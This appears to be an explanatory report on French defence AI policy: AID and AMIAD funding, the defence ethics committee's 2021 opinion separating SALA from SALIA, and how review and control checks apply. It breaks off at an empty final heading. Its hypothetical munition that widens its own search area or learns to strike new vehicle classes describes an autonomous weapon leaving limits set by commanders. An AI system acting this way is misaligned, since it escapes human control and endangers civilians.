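# France's defence innovation agency, its defence ethics committee and lethal autonomous weapons

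## Who funds new French weapons technology, and who advises on its ethics?

France's armed forces ministry has promised not to deploy lethal weapons that act outside all human control, which French officials call SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*). The ministry also pays for research on artificial intelligence, robots and drones, and some of that work will be used in weapons that can carry out parts of an attack by themselves. The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), the ministry's innovation agency, manages much of the money, about a billion euros a year. The Comité d'éthique de la défense (the Committee), a standing body, advises the minister on ethical questions and delivered an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021.

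### The innovation agency

The ministry created AID on 1 September 2018 to bring together people who had been working on defence innovation separately in the armed forces, industry and research. AID is part of the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the directorate that buys France's weapons, and reports to the DGA's head. The DGA may therefore later buy technology that its own agency helped develop. AID had 139 full-time posts in late 2024, a little over half of them civilian.

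AID committed €1.173 billion in 2025, according to *Ouverture*, a summary of the agency's annual report on the defence website Theatrum Belli. For 2024, the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d’activités 2024* reports €986.3 million invested and €919.6 million paid out. The military programming law, which plans French defence spending for 2024 to 2030, sets aside €10 billion for innovation over that period. Nuclear deterrence took the largest share in 2025, at €305.4 million, followed by aircraft and missiles at €243.7 million. These breakdowns go by field, such as naval or space, so they don't show how much went to autonomy. The large increase in payments is expected only in 2027, according to a Sénat report on the 2026 budget.

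The ministry sets its research objectives in a planning document, the *Document de référence de l'orientation de l'innovation de défense* (DrOID), which it updates every year and reissues in a major new version every two years. The priorities come from the programming law and include artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons, lasers and quantum sensors.

AID runs four types of project. Defence technology projects develop the technology that future military equipment will need. Research projects go to universities, laboratories and engineering schools. Acceleration projects adapt civilian technology for military use, and participatory projects support ideas from the ministry's own staff. Outsiders mostly deal with AID through a few smaller schemes. The national research funding agency, ANR, describes these schemes for applicants in *Appels à projets financés par le Ministère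 des Armées* and runs the ASTRID competitions on AID's behalf.

| Channel | Money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Theses | About €8m a year; €65,000 to €130,000 each | Around 120 doctoral projects a year |
| ASTRID | About €12m a year; up to €400,000 per project | Early research with civilian and military uses, by a team that includes a French laboratory |
| ASTRID Maturation | €5m a year; up to €800,000 per project | Follow-up work in which a laboratory and a company bring earlier defence-funded research closer to use |
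| RAPID | About €35m a year; €750,000 on average | A subsidy of 25% to 80% for development by firms with fewer than 2,000 employees |
| Acceleration contracts | €10m to €15m a year | A quick trial of a promising product, or a search for an answer to a known need |

In 2025, AID committed €138.5 million to research and capturing outside innovation, only about 12% of its total commitments. Weapons development itself runs mainly through defence technology projects. In 2024, AID and the DGA launched more than 100 of these projects or new phases of them, aiming to use the results in weapons for the forces.

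Scientists judge each ASTRID proposal on its originality, its feasibility and the quality of the team. Ministry representatives then weigh the importance of the defence need, the added value and the project's risk, and one of them follows the work to the end. ANR's summary of these criteria includes nothing about how much control a human would keep over an eventual weapon. This omission is less surprising because ASTRID funds work at levels 1 to 4 on a nine-point scale of technological maturity, when nobody can yet say which weapon, if any, will use the result. The question of human control becomes harder to postpone as a technology matures.

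### What Florence Parly refused at Saclay

On 5 April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, presented the ministry's plans for artificial intelligence at Saclay, a research campus near Paris. In *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, Parly (2019) described "killer robots" as systems that could act without any human supervision, change the mission framework humans had set, or even assign themselves new missions. She said no such system existed on any battlefield.

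Parly rejected the idea of letting a machine decide who lives and who dies if it acts entirely by itself and nobody can control it. She said France would not deploy such systems, which she called contrary to all French principles and of no operational interest to a state whose armies respect international law.

This refusal covers only the deployment of weapons that are fully autonomous and beyond all human control. Parly did not rule out research, or autonomy in weapons as such. She said that however automated or autonomous French weapons became, they would remain subordinate to human command, meaning that people define and validate a weapon's operating rules, rules of use and rules of engagement, and keep "sufficient" control over it in the field. She did not say how much control is sufficient. A weapon that finds and strikes a target by itself, within limits an officer set beforehand,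 would seem to be allowed.

Parly gave three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of commanders. The relevant law is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at military targets. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Its principle of precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to check the target, do what is feasible to spare civilians, and call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

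In the same speech, Parly promised €100 million a year for core AI work from 2019 to 2025, a coordination cell of about ten experts inside AID, stricter legal review of new weapons, and an ethics committee. She also warned that AI systems can fail. A piece of sticky tape can cause one to make mistakes, she said, and people can corrupt the data it learns from. She had therefore asked the DGA to write a guide to the controlled development of AI.

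### AI work at AID, and what passed to AMIAD

The coordination cell did end up inside AID. Le Hénanff (2024), in *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, a budget report to the National Assembly, describes AID as the authority in charge of developing AI in the ministry until 2024. It did this through the cell, whose staff ran exchanges between the ministry's services and tracked all their AI projects.

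AID also paid for research of its own choosing. In 2021 a special ASTRID call on artificial intelligence funded five projects for €1.48 million, and another on robotics funded seven for €1.8 million. Some of the work is on what officials call trustworthy AI. In the 2023 edition of the DrOID, the Ministère des Armées listed three lines of research:

- explainable AI, meaning systems whose output a human user can understand and accept, including hybrids of symbolic and numerical methods;
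- frugal and embedded AI, which learns from little data or runs on the equipment itself;
- methods to evaluate, verify and qualify AI systems.

The last of these probably matters most for human control. A commander who is responsible for a weapon needs some assurance of how its software will behave, and engineers would learn this through testing.

AID's more recent projects are closer to battlefield use. In 2025 it was backing software that re-identifies targets, and it helped run MOBILEX, a competition in which seven teams tried to make ground vehicles drive themselves over difficult terrain. It also supported CoHoMa, an army challenge in which ten teams worked with autonomous and remotely operated machines in the field. According to Theatrum Belli, the organisers concluded that machines can already gather intelligence, keep watch and support troops in contact with the enemy, but cannot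 conduct combat alone.

On 1 May 2024 the ministry created an AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD). It reports to the minister, not to the DGA, and it took over the coordination cell's mission. AMIAD carries out the ministry's AI policy, acts as its technical authority on AI, and builds some systems with its own engineers. Its work covers office software, tools that help officers make decisions, and AI on board drones, vehicles and ships. It gained computing power when Asgard, the ministry's AI supercomputer, entered service in September 2025, according to *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026). In February 2026 AMIAD agreed with the engineering school ENSTA to set up a joint laboratory for robotics and defence AI, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un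 laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*.

AID still steers innovation that involves AI, and AMIAD lends it technical expertise, notably on the defence technology projects. In October 2024 the two agencies were finishing a charter to define their roles. Le Hénanff nevertheless cited the overlap between them as a sign that responsibility for military AI remained uncertain.

The budgets are also unclear. The ministry plans to spend nearly €2 billion on AI and data between 2024 and 2030, but AMIAD cannot freely decide how to spend most of it. AMIAD's own running costs were about €2 million in 2025. That cannot have covered the salaries of the 105 people who worked there at the start of the year, and AMIAD planned to have 300 in 2026. There is no AI figure for AID because the ministry spreads its AI research over several budget lines. Le Hénanff complained that this makes the effort hard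 to assess and asked for a clearer breakdown.

Part of the money lies outside both agencies. At a hearing in January 2025, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all of its AI funds to AMIAD, and that many programmes, including a future combat drone, stayed with the DGA (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). Any estimate of what France spends on autonomy in weapons would therefore have to include the DGA's programmes, but the published figures do not list that spending separately.

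### The ethics committee

Rondepierre also told the deputies that AMIAD does not write the ministry's AI ethics. It works with the Committee, whose members had visited the agency the year before.

The Committee was set up in January 2020, nine months after Parly announced it. She wanted it to help ministers make decisions and look ahead, first on new technologies and their use in defence, then, if necessary, on other changes in the military profession. Its members come from inside and outside the ministry because Parly wanted the ministry's civilians and soldiers to test their thinking against outsiders from science, philosophy, law and history. She also expected members to talk with the national bioethics committee and with ethics bodies in research and industry. She said France would be the first major military power with a permanent body of this kind.

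The Committee's only power is to give opinions on questions the minister refers to it. It cannot approve budgets, license weapons or halt a project that AID has decided to fund, so its influence depends on whether ministers, commanders and engineers follow its recommendations. At the 2025 hearing, the Socialist deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether such a committee was enough, given the speed of change. Rondepierre replied that this was probably not for him to judge, but that AMIAD could show deputies evidence of how it had applied the ministry's ethical approach to any particular system.

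Parly asked the Committee about "autonomous lethal weapon systems" on 10 January 2020. The members reviewed French and international law and publications on the subject by soldiers, researchers and defence think tanks, and met experts and officials. They delivered the Ministère des Armées' *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) on 29 April 2021.

The ethics committee excluded the gendarmerie, France's military police force, from its study. It also excluded software that only helps humans decide, even when used in combat, on the grounds that such software is not lethal in itself and raises separate questions. This is a sizeable omission, since a program that proposes targets to an officer can influence who is killed, and the members accepted that such tools raise ethical issues they might take up later. They also distrusted the word "autonomous". They argued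 that a machine does not make its own laws as a person does, because its autonomy rests on automation, which rests on software whose rules people wrote.

The starting point was the French soldier's legal position. Military regulations forbid officers to give unlawful orders and subordinates to carry them out. Both can be prosecuted for war crimes under the French penal code and the statute of the International Criminal Court. If a weapon does something nobody ordered, it is not obvious whom a court should try.

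The Committee chose to draw up a general method, with six principles and 25 guidelines, rather than judge weapons one by one. It separated SALA from weapons to which commanders assign tasks within set limits (SALIA). Its first guideline is to review the opinion regularly, because weapons stay in service for decades and the technology inside them changes much faster.

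## Which autonomous weapons does the 2021 opinion reject, and which does it allow?

The Committee sorted weapons by what their software can do and what commanders must still do themselves. It took its definition of autonomy from robotics, where an autonomous machine works independently of people and other machines. Such a machine computes non-trivial actions and carries them out in a changing environment, while keeping to its designers' specification. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense and still stay within limits that people set, so the Committee could reject some autonomous weapons and accept others.

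### Four classes of weapon

Remotely operated weapons fall outside the opinion. A crew controls them from a distance through a communications link, as with the Reaper drone.

Automated weapons do not make decisions in the robotics sense. The Committee's examples are a naval mine that detects a warship and the proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile, each of which has one main sensor and one main reaction. The Committee also classed the low-level functions of larger weapons, such as holding altitude, as automation, and saw no particular ethical problem in them.

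Paragraph 52 of the Ministère des Armées text defines the other two classes. A SALA is a lethal weapon whose programming lets it change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the framework of use that people have set. Its programming also lets it compute decisions to act when no human commander has assessed the situation.

A SALIA is a lethal weapon to which commanders can assign tasks in the critical functions of identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. Commanders must first assess the situation, and they must limit the tasks in time and space and attach conditions to them. They remain responsible. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse, and that stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report.

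A weapon is a SALA only if it meets both parts of the definition. The French original, the Defense Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), links the two parts more closely, because the weapon uses its rule-changing programming to compute the decision. A weapon that strikes without any human assessment but cannot alter its rules is therefore not a SALA. It is not a SALIA either, because no commander assessed the situation before assigning the task. The Committee would presumably object to such a weapon, but the opinion has no name for it and the formal refusal does not cover it.

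### Why the Committee refused SALA

The government had already given up the use of SALA. The Committee agreed and gave four reasons:

- A SALA would break the chain of command.
- It would conflict with a constitutional principle, that the president and the government must have the armed forces freely at their disposal.
- Nobody could be sure that it would comply with international humanitarian law.
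- Its use would go against the honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves.

The first two reasons follow almost directly from the definition. If a weapon can rewrite its own limits, the limits that ministers and commanders set no longer bind it.

The legal reason depends more on what software can do. The Committee gave the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not always resolve this dilemma the same way, because the answer depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signs in the surroundings. Programming a machine to handle it would be very hard. The same difficulty would arise with a SALIA used among civilians, so this is an argument for strict limits on SALIA as well as for refusing SALA.

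The Committee feared that giving a machine the job of opening fire could cause an identity crisis in the armed forces, or even destroy their cohesion. Yet it held that assigning some functions to a SALIA is not in itself contrary to military honour or soldiers' dignity. It presumably saw the commander's continuing role as the morally important difference.

The Committee went further than the government's promise by rejecting, in its third principle, the manufacture and export of SALA as well as their use. But it wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that French forces could counter SALA used by others.

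### What makes a SALIA acceptable

The Committee did not approve SALIA as a class. It asked political and military leaders to weigh five expected benefits, the "5 Ps", against the risks, and to go ahead only if five guarantees, the "5 Cs", were in place.

Performance mainly concerns speed and numbers. A defender may have very little time to react to a missile flying at more than five times the speed of sound, or may face a swarm of small armed drones. Pertinence covers handling masses of sensor data and getting through strong defences. Precision could improve because software can take more factors into account when it identifies a target or estimates the harm to bystanders. Protection means keeping soldiers out of danger, for example by sending robots to clear improvised bombs from a route. Permanence is the ability to stay in an area longer than people can.

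Several of these benefits do not require a weapon that fires by itself. A robot can clear a route, and software can sift sensor data, while a person keeps the decision to shoot. The argument for letting the weapon decide is mostly that a human operator would be too slow in fast combat or during attacks by many weapons at once.

One risk is that local people, the French public or soldiers may see force without human intervention as illegitimate. Machine learning relies on correlations that often mean nothing to a person, so a weapon's choices can be hard to explain. Attackers might deceive the weapon or take control of it remotely. Operators may come to trust the machine blindly, or lose confidence in their ability to take over from it. Leaders may use SALIA too readily because no French soldier's life is at stake. Faster reactions are a benefit, but they can also escalate a fight and gradually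 push people out of the decisions.

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Command | Commanders set an employment framework for each mission: the target, area, time, constraints and rules of engagement. Only they may change the targets or cancel the mission. |
| Risk control | Engineers and the forces validate the weapon before it enters service and throughout its life, and share lessons from its use. |
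| Compliance | Lawyers review the weapon's legality at each stage, including when new technology changes its functions. |
| Competence | Soldiers of every rank train with the weapon and learn its limits. |
| Confidence | Engineers qualify the critical functions, France keeps control of the hardware and software, and the ministry formally records who is responsible for what. |

The command guarantee is the main safeguard against a SALIA becoming a SALA. The weapon must never operate without an employment framework, and it must not be able to leave that framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Commanders can give it a new framework in an emergency, but they must explicitly approve the change. One SALIA may not assign another a mission outside the original limits without the commanders' approval.

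The Committee offered no scale for weighing benefits against risks, so two ministers could apply its method in good faith and reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

### One munition in several versions

In an invented example, an officer assesses the situation and sends a munition to search a fixed area for 30 minutes for one class of vehicle, such as mobile missile launchers. If the munition identifies a launcher, it strikes without human approval. If the time runs out, it destroys itself. With adequate safeguards, this munition is a SALIA because the officer has assigned identification and engagement to it within limits that it cannot exceed. The table changes one feature of the example at a time to compare the classes.

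| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The munition proposes a target and an operator approves each strike | Probably SALIA | The software still identifies and classifies targets, which are critical functions |
| It extends its own search area and strikes there without asking | SALA | It changes a limit that the officer set, and strikes where no commander has assessed the situation |
| It requests a larger area and the officer agrees | SALIA | Command has approved a new employment framework |
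| It learns in flight to recognise missile launchers better | SALIA, under conditions | The target, area and time stay the same |
| It learns in flight to strike another class of vehicle | SALA | It changes its rules on engagement beyond the framework |

The version with human approval is harder to classify. The opinion leaves out software that only helps people decide, but this munition also carries a warhead. SALIA therefore seems the better fit, though the Committee did not discuss such a mixed case.

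The Committee accepted that a SALIA might contain software able to change its own rules during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. It suggested keeping machine learning for off-line use, but in its guideline it asked only that the conditions for learning during a mission be clearly specified. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the Committee, put the rule more strictly in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, writing that what a SALIA learns during a mission should not be used to program new tasks without human involvement.

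Neither version covers the case where learning changes what the software classifies as a missile launcher. The munition might then start to strike ordinary lorries, even though the target set in the officer's framework has not changed. The Committee did not specify when better recognition becomes a new rule.

### The naval mine and the Phalanx gun

The Committee classed the naval mine as automated but never formally classified Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships. Once a crew has put it into service, Phalanx detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention. The Committee mentioned it when discussing the risk that SALIA will blur responsibility, and evidently thought the gun close enough to a SALIA to illustrate that risk. If such a gun destroyed an aircraft that was not hostile, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that place, whether that person knew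 it could make such an error, and whether its designers had documented the risk.

Others regard Phalanx as merely automated. In a 2020 report to the National Assembly, *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, de Ganay and Gouttefarde wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome respond automatically to a known threat and cannot adapt if their environment changes. Jeangène Vilmer likewise called mines and some air defences automated, because they always react the same way to the same stimulus.

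The classes therefore depend more on the software's complexity than on how much control a person has at the moment of firing. A mine falls outside the 5 Cs even though nobody approves its explosion, which may come long after the people who laid it have left. A munition that can tell a missile launcher from a lorry has to satisfy all five.

### Does a human take the final decision to fire?

Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, described SALIA as weapons that work within a strictly defined framework, with the final decision to engage left to humans. If this means that a person approves each strike, it differs from what the Committee wrote.

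The Committee lists engagement among the functions that command can assign to the machine. It names only two duties that commanders may never give up, assessing the situation and reporting. It also describes human control as supervision of a weapon's high-level goals rather than direct monitoring of its actions in combat. It suggests that legal reviewers ask whether a weapon should be able to open fire on enemy soldiers or on enemy equipment without human intervention, which implies that the answer can sometimes be yes.

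Pribetich's description is accurate only if "the final decision" means the decision to launch the weapon on a mission whose limits a commander has set. In the 30-minute example, the officer decides that missile launchers in that area may be struck, and the software selects which launcher to strike and when.

The stricter idea, that a person must approve every shot, has French precedents. According to Jeangène Vilmer, President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that a human has to give the green light because someone must take responsibility. De Ganay and Gouttefarde wrote that a commander could delegate part of a mission to a machine but could never entrust the decision to fire to an autonomous system. The Committee's position a year later was more permissive, and its opinion does not require a person to approve every shot.

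### Why proper use is not enough

A single software setting can be the only difference between a SALIA and a SALA, as with the munition that may or may not extend its own search area. Under the Committee's fifth principle, the distinction must rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on people using the weapon properly. These safeguards, such as devices, certification or design features, must prevent failures, misuse and the surrender of human prerogatives. For example, a weapon might destroy itself if it loses contact with command, or commanders might have to confirm an order by two different means.

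In reaching this principle, the Committee conceded in paragraph 55 that overriding the specification could exceptionally bring an operational advantage, and that command might then find this acceptable. On its face, this seems to permit using a SALA when the stakes are high enough.

On a better reading, the Defense Ethics Committee seems to have been warning that commanders under pressure will be tempted by the option, which is a reason not to leave the limits to their judgment alone. In the French text, the committee wrote that the option might *appear* acceptable to command, and it concluded in the next sentence that the limits must therefore depend on safeguards. The rules on emergencies support this reading, since they let command approve a new framework but do not let the weapon create one.

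The looser reading still has some support. Later in the opinion, the Committee wrote that studying SALIA function by function could bring out "possible acceptable departures from set principles", but gave no example. The English and French versions also differ on why SALIA are tolerable. In the English version, it is because their autonomy is limited *and* the chain of command controls their use. The French version has "or", so either condition might be enough. The definitions in paragraph 52 are stricter, and are probably a better guide to what the Committee meant.

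### Is the line in the right place?

Jeangène Vilmer raised the objection that France has given up something nobody wanted, and called it a legitimate concern. He described the narrowness of the SALA definition as its most important aspect, and said that such weapons did not yet exist. He thought some existing weapons could count as SALIA, including Israel's Harop and Turkey's Kargu-2, two loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. France's refusal does not cover these weapons, although they are much closer than SALA to what people fear when they talk about killer robots.

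In *Deus ex machina*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, De Rochegonde (2022) also reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons that leave people entirely out of the decision loop. She considered their development neither desirable nor possible at the time. In June 2026 Pribetich was more cautious, saying that fully autonomous weapons remained limited and that people still debated whether any were operational, but that development was rapid.

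Jeangène Vilmer replied that the Committee had not meant to legitimise any category of weapon. He argued that autonomy will enter weapons gradually, though people tend to assume that a weapon is either autonomous or not, so the discussion should centre on partial autonomy and the conditions for accepting it. This is a fair account of the opinion, which devotes far more space to the conditions for SALIA than to the refusal of SALA. The Committee also thought that SALA could be possible in the medium term and that terrorist groups or some states might seek them.

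The class of rejected weapons may be less empty than this exchange suggests. A munition that extends its own search area doesn't need very advanced AI, and it appears to meet the definition in paragraph 52. Whether the opinion rejects it depends largely on whether a SALA has to be *fully* autonomous. The French text of the third principle equates SALAs with fully autonomous weapons, and the armed forces' doctrine centre defines a fully autonomous system as one that command can neither control nor deactivate. By that definition, the opinion would not reject such a munition if command could switch it off. An annex to the opinion also acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross would call some weapons autonomous that French doctrine calls semi-autonomous.

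In 2020 de Ganay and Gouttefarde had already defined SALA more broadly, as weapons that can choose and engage a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. They took this wording from Jeangène Vilmer's evidence to them. The original 30-minute munition would be a SALA under their definition but a SALIA under the 2021 one.

The two deputies then narrowed their definition. They used a six-level scale by Thierry Berthier, a researcher linked to the Saint-Cyr military academies, which runs from full remote control (L0) to a weapon with no human oversight (L5). At L4, a weapon selects its target and fires, but a supervisor can switch it off. At L5, people can stop it only by destroying it. De Ganay and Gouttefarde counted only L5 as SALA, so the munition would qualify only if nobody could switch it off after launch. They might still have rejected it with a working abort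 link, because they ruled out letting an autonomous system decide to fire. The Committee's definition does not depend on such a link, and French doctrine allows a semi-autonomous weapon to lose contact if it keeps to the last framework it received.

Pribetich made a different objection. He called the French criterion too formal and said states could get around it by building weapons just below the threshold while keeping the ability to raise their autonomy quickly. He expected states to do so in a war. He loosely compared this approach to that of a country that stays just short of a nuclear weapon.

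This is probably the more serious of the two objections, because the Committee had already accepted its main premise, that commanders may see an advantage in exceeding the limits (paragraph 55). The Committee's answer is to build the limits into the weapon and to require a regulated technical and operational process before anyone changes the weapon's field of employment. That would slow a ministry that follows its own rules, but it offers less reassurance to other states, which cannot easily inspect French software or know how fast an update could remove a limit.

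Pribetich would instead ask whether human control is real rather than formal, and whether one can identify who exercises it. His test would exclude a weapon whose operator approves every strike without time to think, while the Committee's definitions could allow such a weapon. But he admitted that diplomats have not yet defined meaningful human control well enough, and engineers would find his test hard to apply to a weapon before anyone has used it.

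## Must weapons funded as innovation projects stay under human control?

The Committee rejected SALA but wanted France to keep researching autonomy so that it would not fall behind technically and could defend itself against such weapons.

The members attached conditions to this permission in the 2021 opinion, published by the Ministère des Armées. They asked for a strict ethical framework and compliance procedures to keep research from drifting towards weapons that could escape human control. They also wanted someone to assess, during research, design and use, whether a SALIA weakens human control and whether letting a machine use force is acceptable. They did not say who should make this assessment for a research project.

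The Committee gave AID no stated role in checking the projects that AID finances, although AID would be an obvious candidate because it pays for much of the work. The Committee mentioned AID only once, in a paragraph on proliferation (paragraph 104), as one of the bodies that might examine export control, alongside the interministerial commission on arms exports and Parliament's office for scientific and technological choices.

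The line between research and manufacture is also unclear. To learn how to defeat a SALA, engineers may have to build something close to one. The Committee rejected manufacture but did not say whether building a prototype counts as manufacture. This matters because the ministry's 2023 innovation plan, the DrOID, included two kinds of demonstrator, those that only test a technology and prototypes that the forces can use if they work.

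### The recommended checks, in order

Suppose AID funds the munition described earlier, which searches a fixed area for 30 minutes and strikes any missile launcher it identifies. The Committee's guidelines would apply from the moment officers write down the military need.

**Risk and value analysis (G16).** Staff would ask what could go wrong with each of the munition's functions and whether the benefit justifies the risk. Appendix 5 of the opinion supplies questions for this kind of work, such as what criteria the software uses to recognise a target, how late command can cancel the strike, and what the weapon must do if it is unsure of the target or of the harm to bystanders. It makes sense to ask these questions early because the answers affect the design. For example, if command must be able to cancel a strike until the last second, the munition needs a radio link that works until then.

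**Validation (G13).** Engineers would test the munition's performance, and the forces would test whether they can use it as their doctrine requires.

**Legal review (G15).** When France studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Under French procedure, lawyers review the weapon as needed during preparation, production and operational use. They must review it again if a new component or a change of doctrine alters its functions enough to cast doubt on their earlier opinion.

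The Committee wanted a full review whenever a lethal weapon gains decision-making autonomy, using methods suited to the new problems this raises. For this munition, the lawyers would have to review more than the warhead, because they would need to know how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher in the kind of terrain where the army plans to use it.

Article 36 has no separate test for human control, which matters in the review only as far as the weapon needs it to comply with the law. A munition that is very accurate in an empty desert might pass the review for use there with little supervision, even if it did not meet the Committee's other guarantees.

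To qualify the munition under G18, engineers would have to show formally that its critical functions meet their specification. The Committee suggested the most extensive qualification for functions that combine high impact with little supervision, and the munition's decision to strike is plainly one of these. Qualification should also make it possible to investigate incidents, so the munition would probably have to transmit or store a record of what it detected.

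**Employment framework (G6).** An officer would set the munition's limits before each launch and could change the mission within the weapon's approved field of use. Moving the munition from open desert into a town would probably change that field, and the officer could not make that change alone.

**Means of regaining control (G17).** The options include a constant communications link, tracking of the weapon's position, and a device that aborts the attack or brings the weapon back. The Committee saw an off switch as one of several solutions and asked for emergency deactivation only "if necessary". It also wanted soldiers to have enough information to predict what the weapon will do next. Operators can abort a mistaken attack only if they notice the mistake.

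| Check | Binding or advice? |
|---|---|
| Risk and value analysis | Advice. The Committee proposed adding the method to existing procurement rules. |
| Validation | The specific process for autonomy is advice. A chief of staff must already decide whether to bring a weapon into service. |
| Legal review | Binding, under Article 36 and French procedure. Special methods for autonomy are advice. |
| Qualification of critical functions | Advice, as far as it concerns autonomous decisions. |
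| Employment framework | Advice as a rule for SALIA. The law of war and French criminal law bind commanders in any case. |
| Means of regaining control | Advice. |

The ministry is thus free to ignore most of the checks that deal most directly with human control. A minister could change this by adopting the Committee's 2021 opinion and turning its guidelines into instructions, but it is unclear whether any minister has formally done so. The Committee returned to military AI in January 2025, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. It quoted its 2021 paragraphs on legal review but mentioned no decision to adopt them, and it left the final choice on deployment to "the responsible authorities".

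The French Ministry of the Armed Forces did at least adopt the Committee's term SALIA. Its *Document de référence de l'orientation de l'innovation de défense* (2022) lists SALIA among the themes for operational studies, which the armed forces staff uses to think about future needs before technology projects begin. The Committee wanted the risk analysis to start at about that stage, but the listing is weak evidence that anyone carried it out.

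### Does AID's money come with a condition?

The closest thing to a condition is a phrase in the 2023 DrOID. Describing what AI could bring to robotics, the Ministère des Armées mentioned decision-making autonomy for basic functions "qui ne retirent jamais l'homme de la chaîne de décision de létalité" (which never take the human out of the chain of lethal decisions). The ministry also wrote that it would develop ground robots able to cooperate with soldiers and work under their control.

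The phrase does not specify where in the chain the human must be. It might mean that someone approves each strike, or only that an officer launches the weapon within set limits. More importantly, it is a statement of intent in a planning document. Applicants for funding do not commit to it, and the ministry set no consequence for breaking it.

The ministry's wording on ethics also became a little weaker between the two editions. In 2022 the AI roadmap called for perfect mastery of ethics, trust, robustness and the ability to embed AI in equipment. The matching sentence in 2023 replaces ethics with sovereignty. This may be only an editing change, since the lines of research stayed the same.

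The calls for projects are more important, because they set terms that applicants must meet. AID funds the entire ASTRID programme. The eligibility rules in ANR's *Accompagnement spécifique des travaux d'intérêt Défense (ASTRID)* (2025) require each proposal to comply with the research agency's policy on ethics and scientific integrity. The other rules cover matters such as team make-up, project length and the maturity of the technology. None requires human control over a weapon that might result. The organisers can impose strict conditions, since they disqualify any team that discusses its proposal with ministry experts while the competition is open.

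For RAPID, the subsidy for smaller firms, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces said in 2022 that AID favours projects that contribute indirectly to its plans for future equipment and could be ready in time for a weapons programme. It mentioned no requirement for human control there either.

Nothing in these plans or in the ASTRID eligibility rules supports the claim that AID funding requires human control, though individual contracts could still include such a term. Ministry policy, beginning with Parly's promise in 2019, and the law of war constrain AID-funded weapons, and both apply regardless of who paid for the research.

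A rule attached to the weapon may be better than a condition on AID's grants, because it covers a lot of work that the condition would miss. Under a navy scheme called Perseus, for example, companies lend promising equipment for trials on warships and either pay for the work themselves or charge modest sums. AMIAD also builds systems with its own engineers.

### COLIBRI and LARINAE

In 2022 AID launched two calls, COLIBRI and LARINAE, for low-cost munitions. The ministry's term for such weapons is *munitions téléopérées* (remotely operated munitions). An operator flies one towards a target, and it destroys itself in the strike. By 2023 the ministry was preparing a first weapons programme to follow the calls.

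The 2021 opinion does not cover remotely operated weapons, so the Committee's guidelines for SALIA don't apply to these munitions as long as a person does the targeting. French doctrine allows a remotely operated system to have some automatic functions, such as returning to base if it loses its link. But if software began identifying or choosing targets, the munition would probably become a SALIA, even if the ministry still called it remotely operated.

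There are good military reasons to make that change. The ministry noted in 2022 that counter-drone systems were getting better at jamming remote controls. When the link to its operator fails, a munition is useless unless it can finish the attack alone.

The ministry's calls asked companies for an operational result instead of giving them a technical specification, and the ministry credited this approach with bringing in more varied and innovative ideas. The approach probably also gives bidders more say in how much of the work the software does. Unless the buyer asks the Appendix 5 questions when comparing bids, a company may decide the answers before the buyer has considered them.

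### The armed surface drone and Pendragon

France began a project for an armed surface drone in 2025. The Committee's concerns about such a vessel would depend largely on which functions are autonomous. Navy crews have tried NAZDAC, a navigation system from the company Safran that helps a fast boat hold its course in contested areas. Steering is a low-level function, so an armed boat that steers itself would raise few of the Committee's concerns if a sailor selected the target and fired.

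A boat that classifies other vessels and attacks them would be a SALIA at best. Its software would have to tell a warship from a fishing boat, and the crew ashore would need to know what the boat should do if it lost contact. The navy is also interested in drones that work together. During the ORION 2023 exercise, the company Arkeocean tested coordinated underwater drones, and the ministry concluded they could be useful against surface ships.

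Pendragon, a robotic combat unit that AMIAD plans for 2027, raises the question of control on a larger scale. AMIAD leads the project, so any conditions on AID's grants might not apply to it. The ministry's general policy on robots, set out in the 2023 DrOID, is that people stay in the chain of lethal decisions, but the DrOID also calls for swarms that organise themselves by sharing out tasks during a mission.

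These two aims are compatible up to a point. If an officer orders a group of robots to search a village, they can divide the streets among themselves and stay within the officer's framework. But if one robot sends another to attack a vehicle beyond the village, it breaks the Committee's rule against one SALIA sending another outside that framework by itself.

The harder problem is whether one officer can assess the situation for many machines at once, since reports from a dozen robots help only if someone has time to read them. The army's CoHoMa II challenge in 2023 gives some idea of the task. Fifteen teams each used a lead vehicle with ground robots and aerial drones to cross about a kilometre of terrain, find and neutralise objectives, and send regular reports.

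### What the 2025 opinion changed

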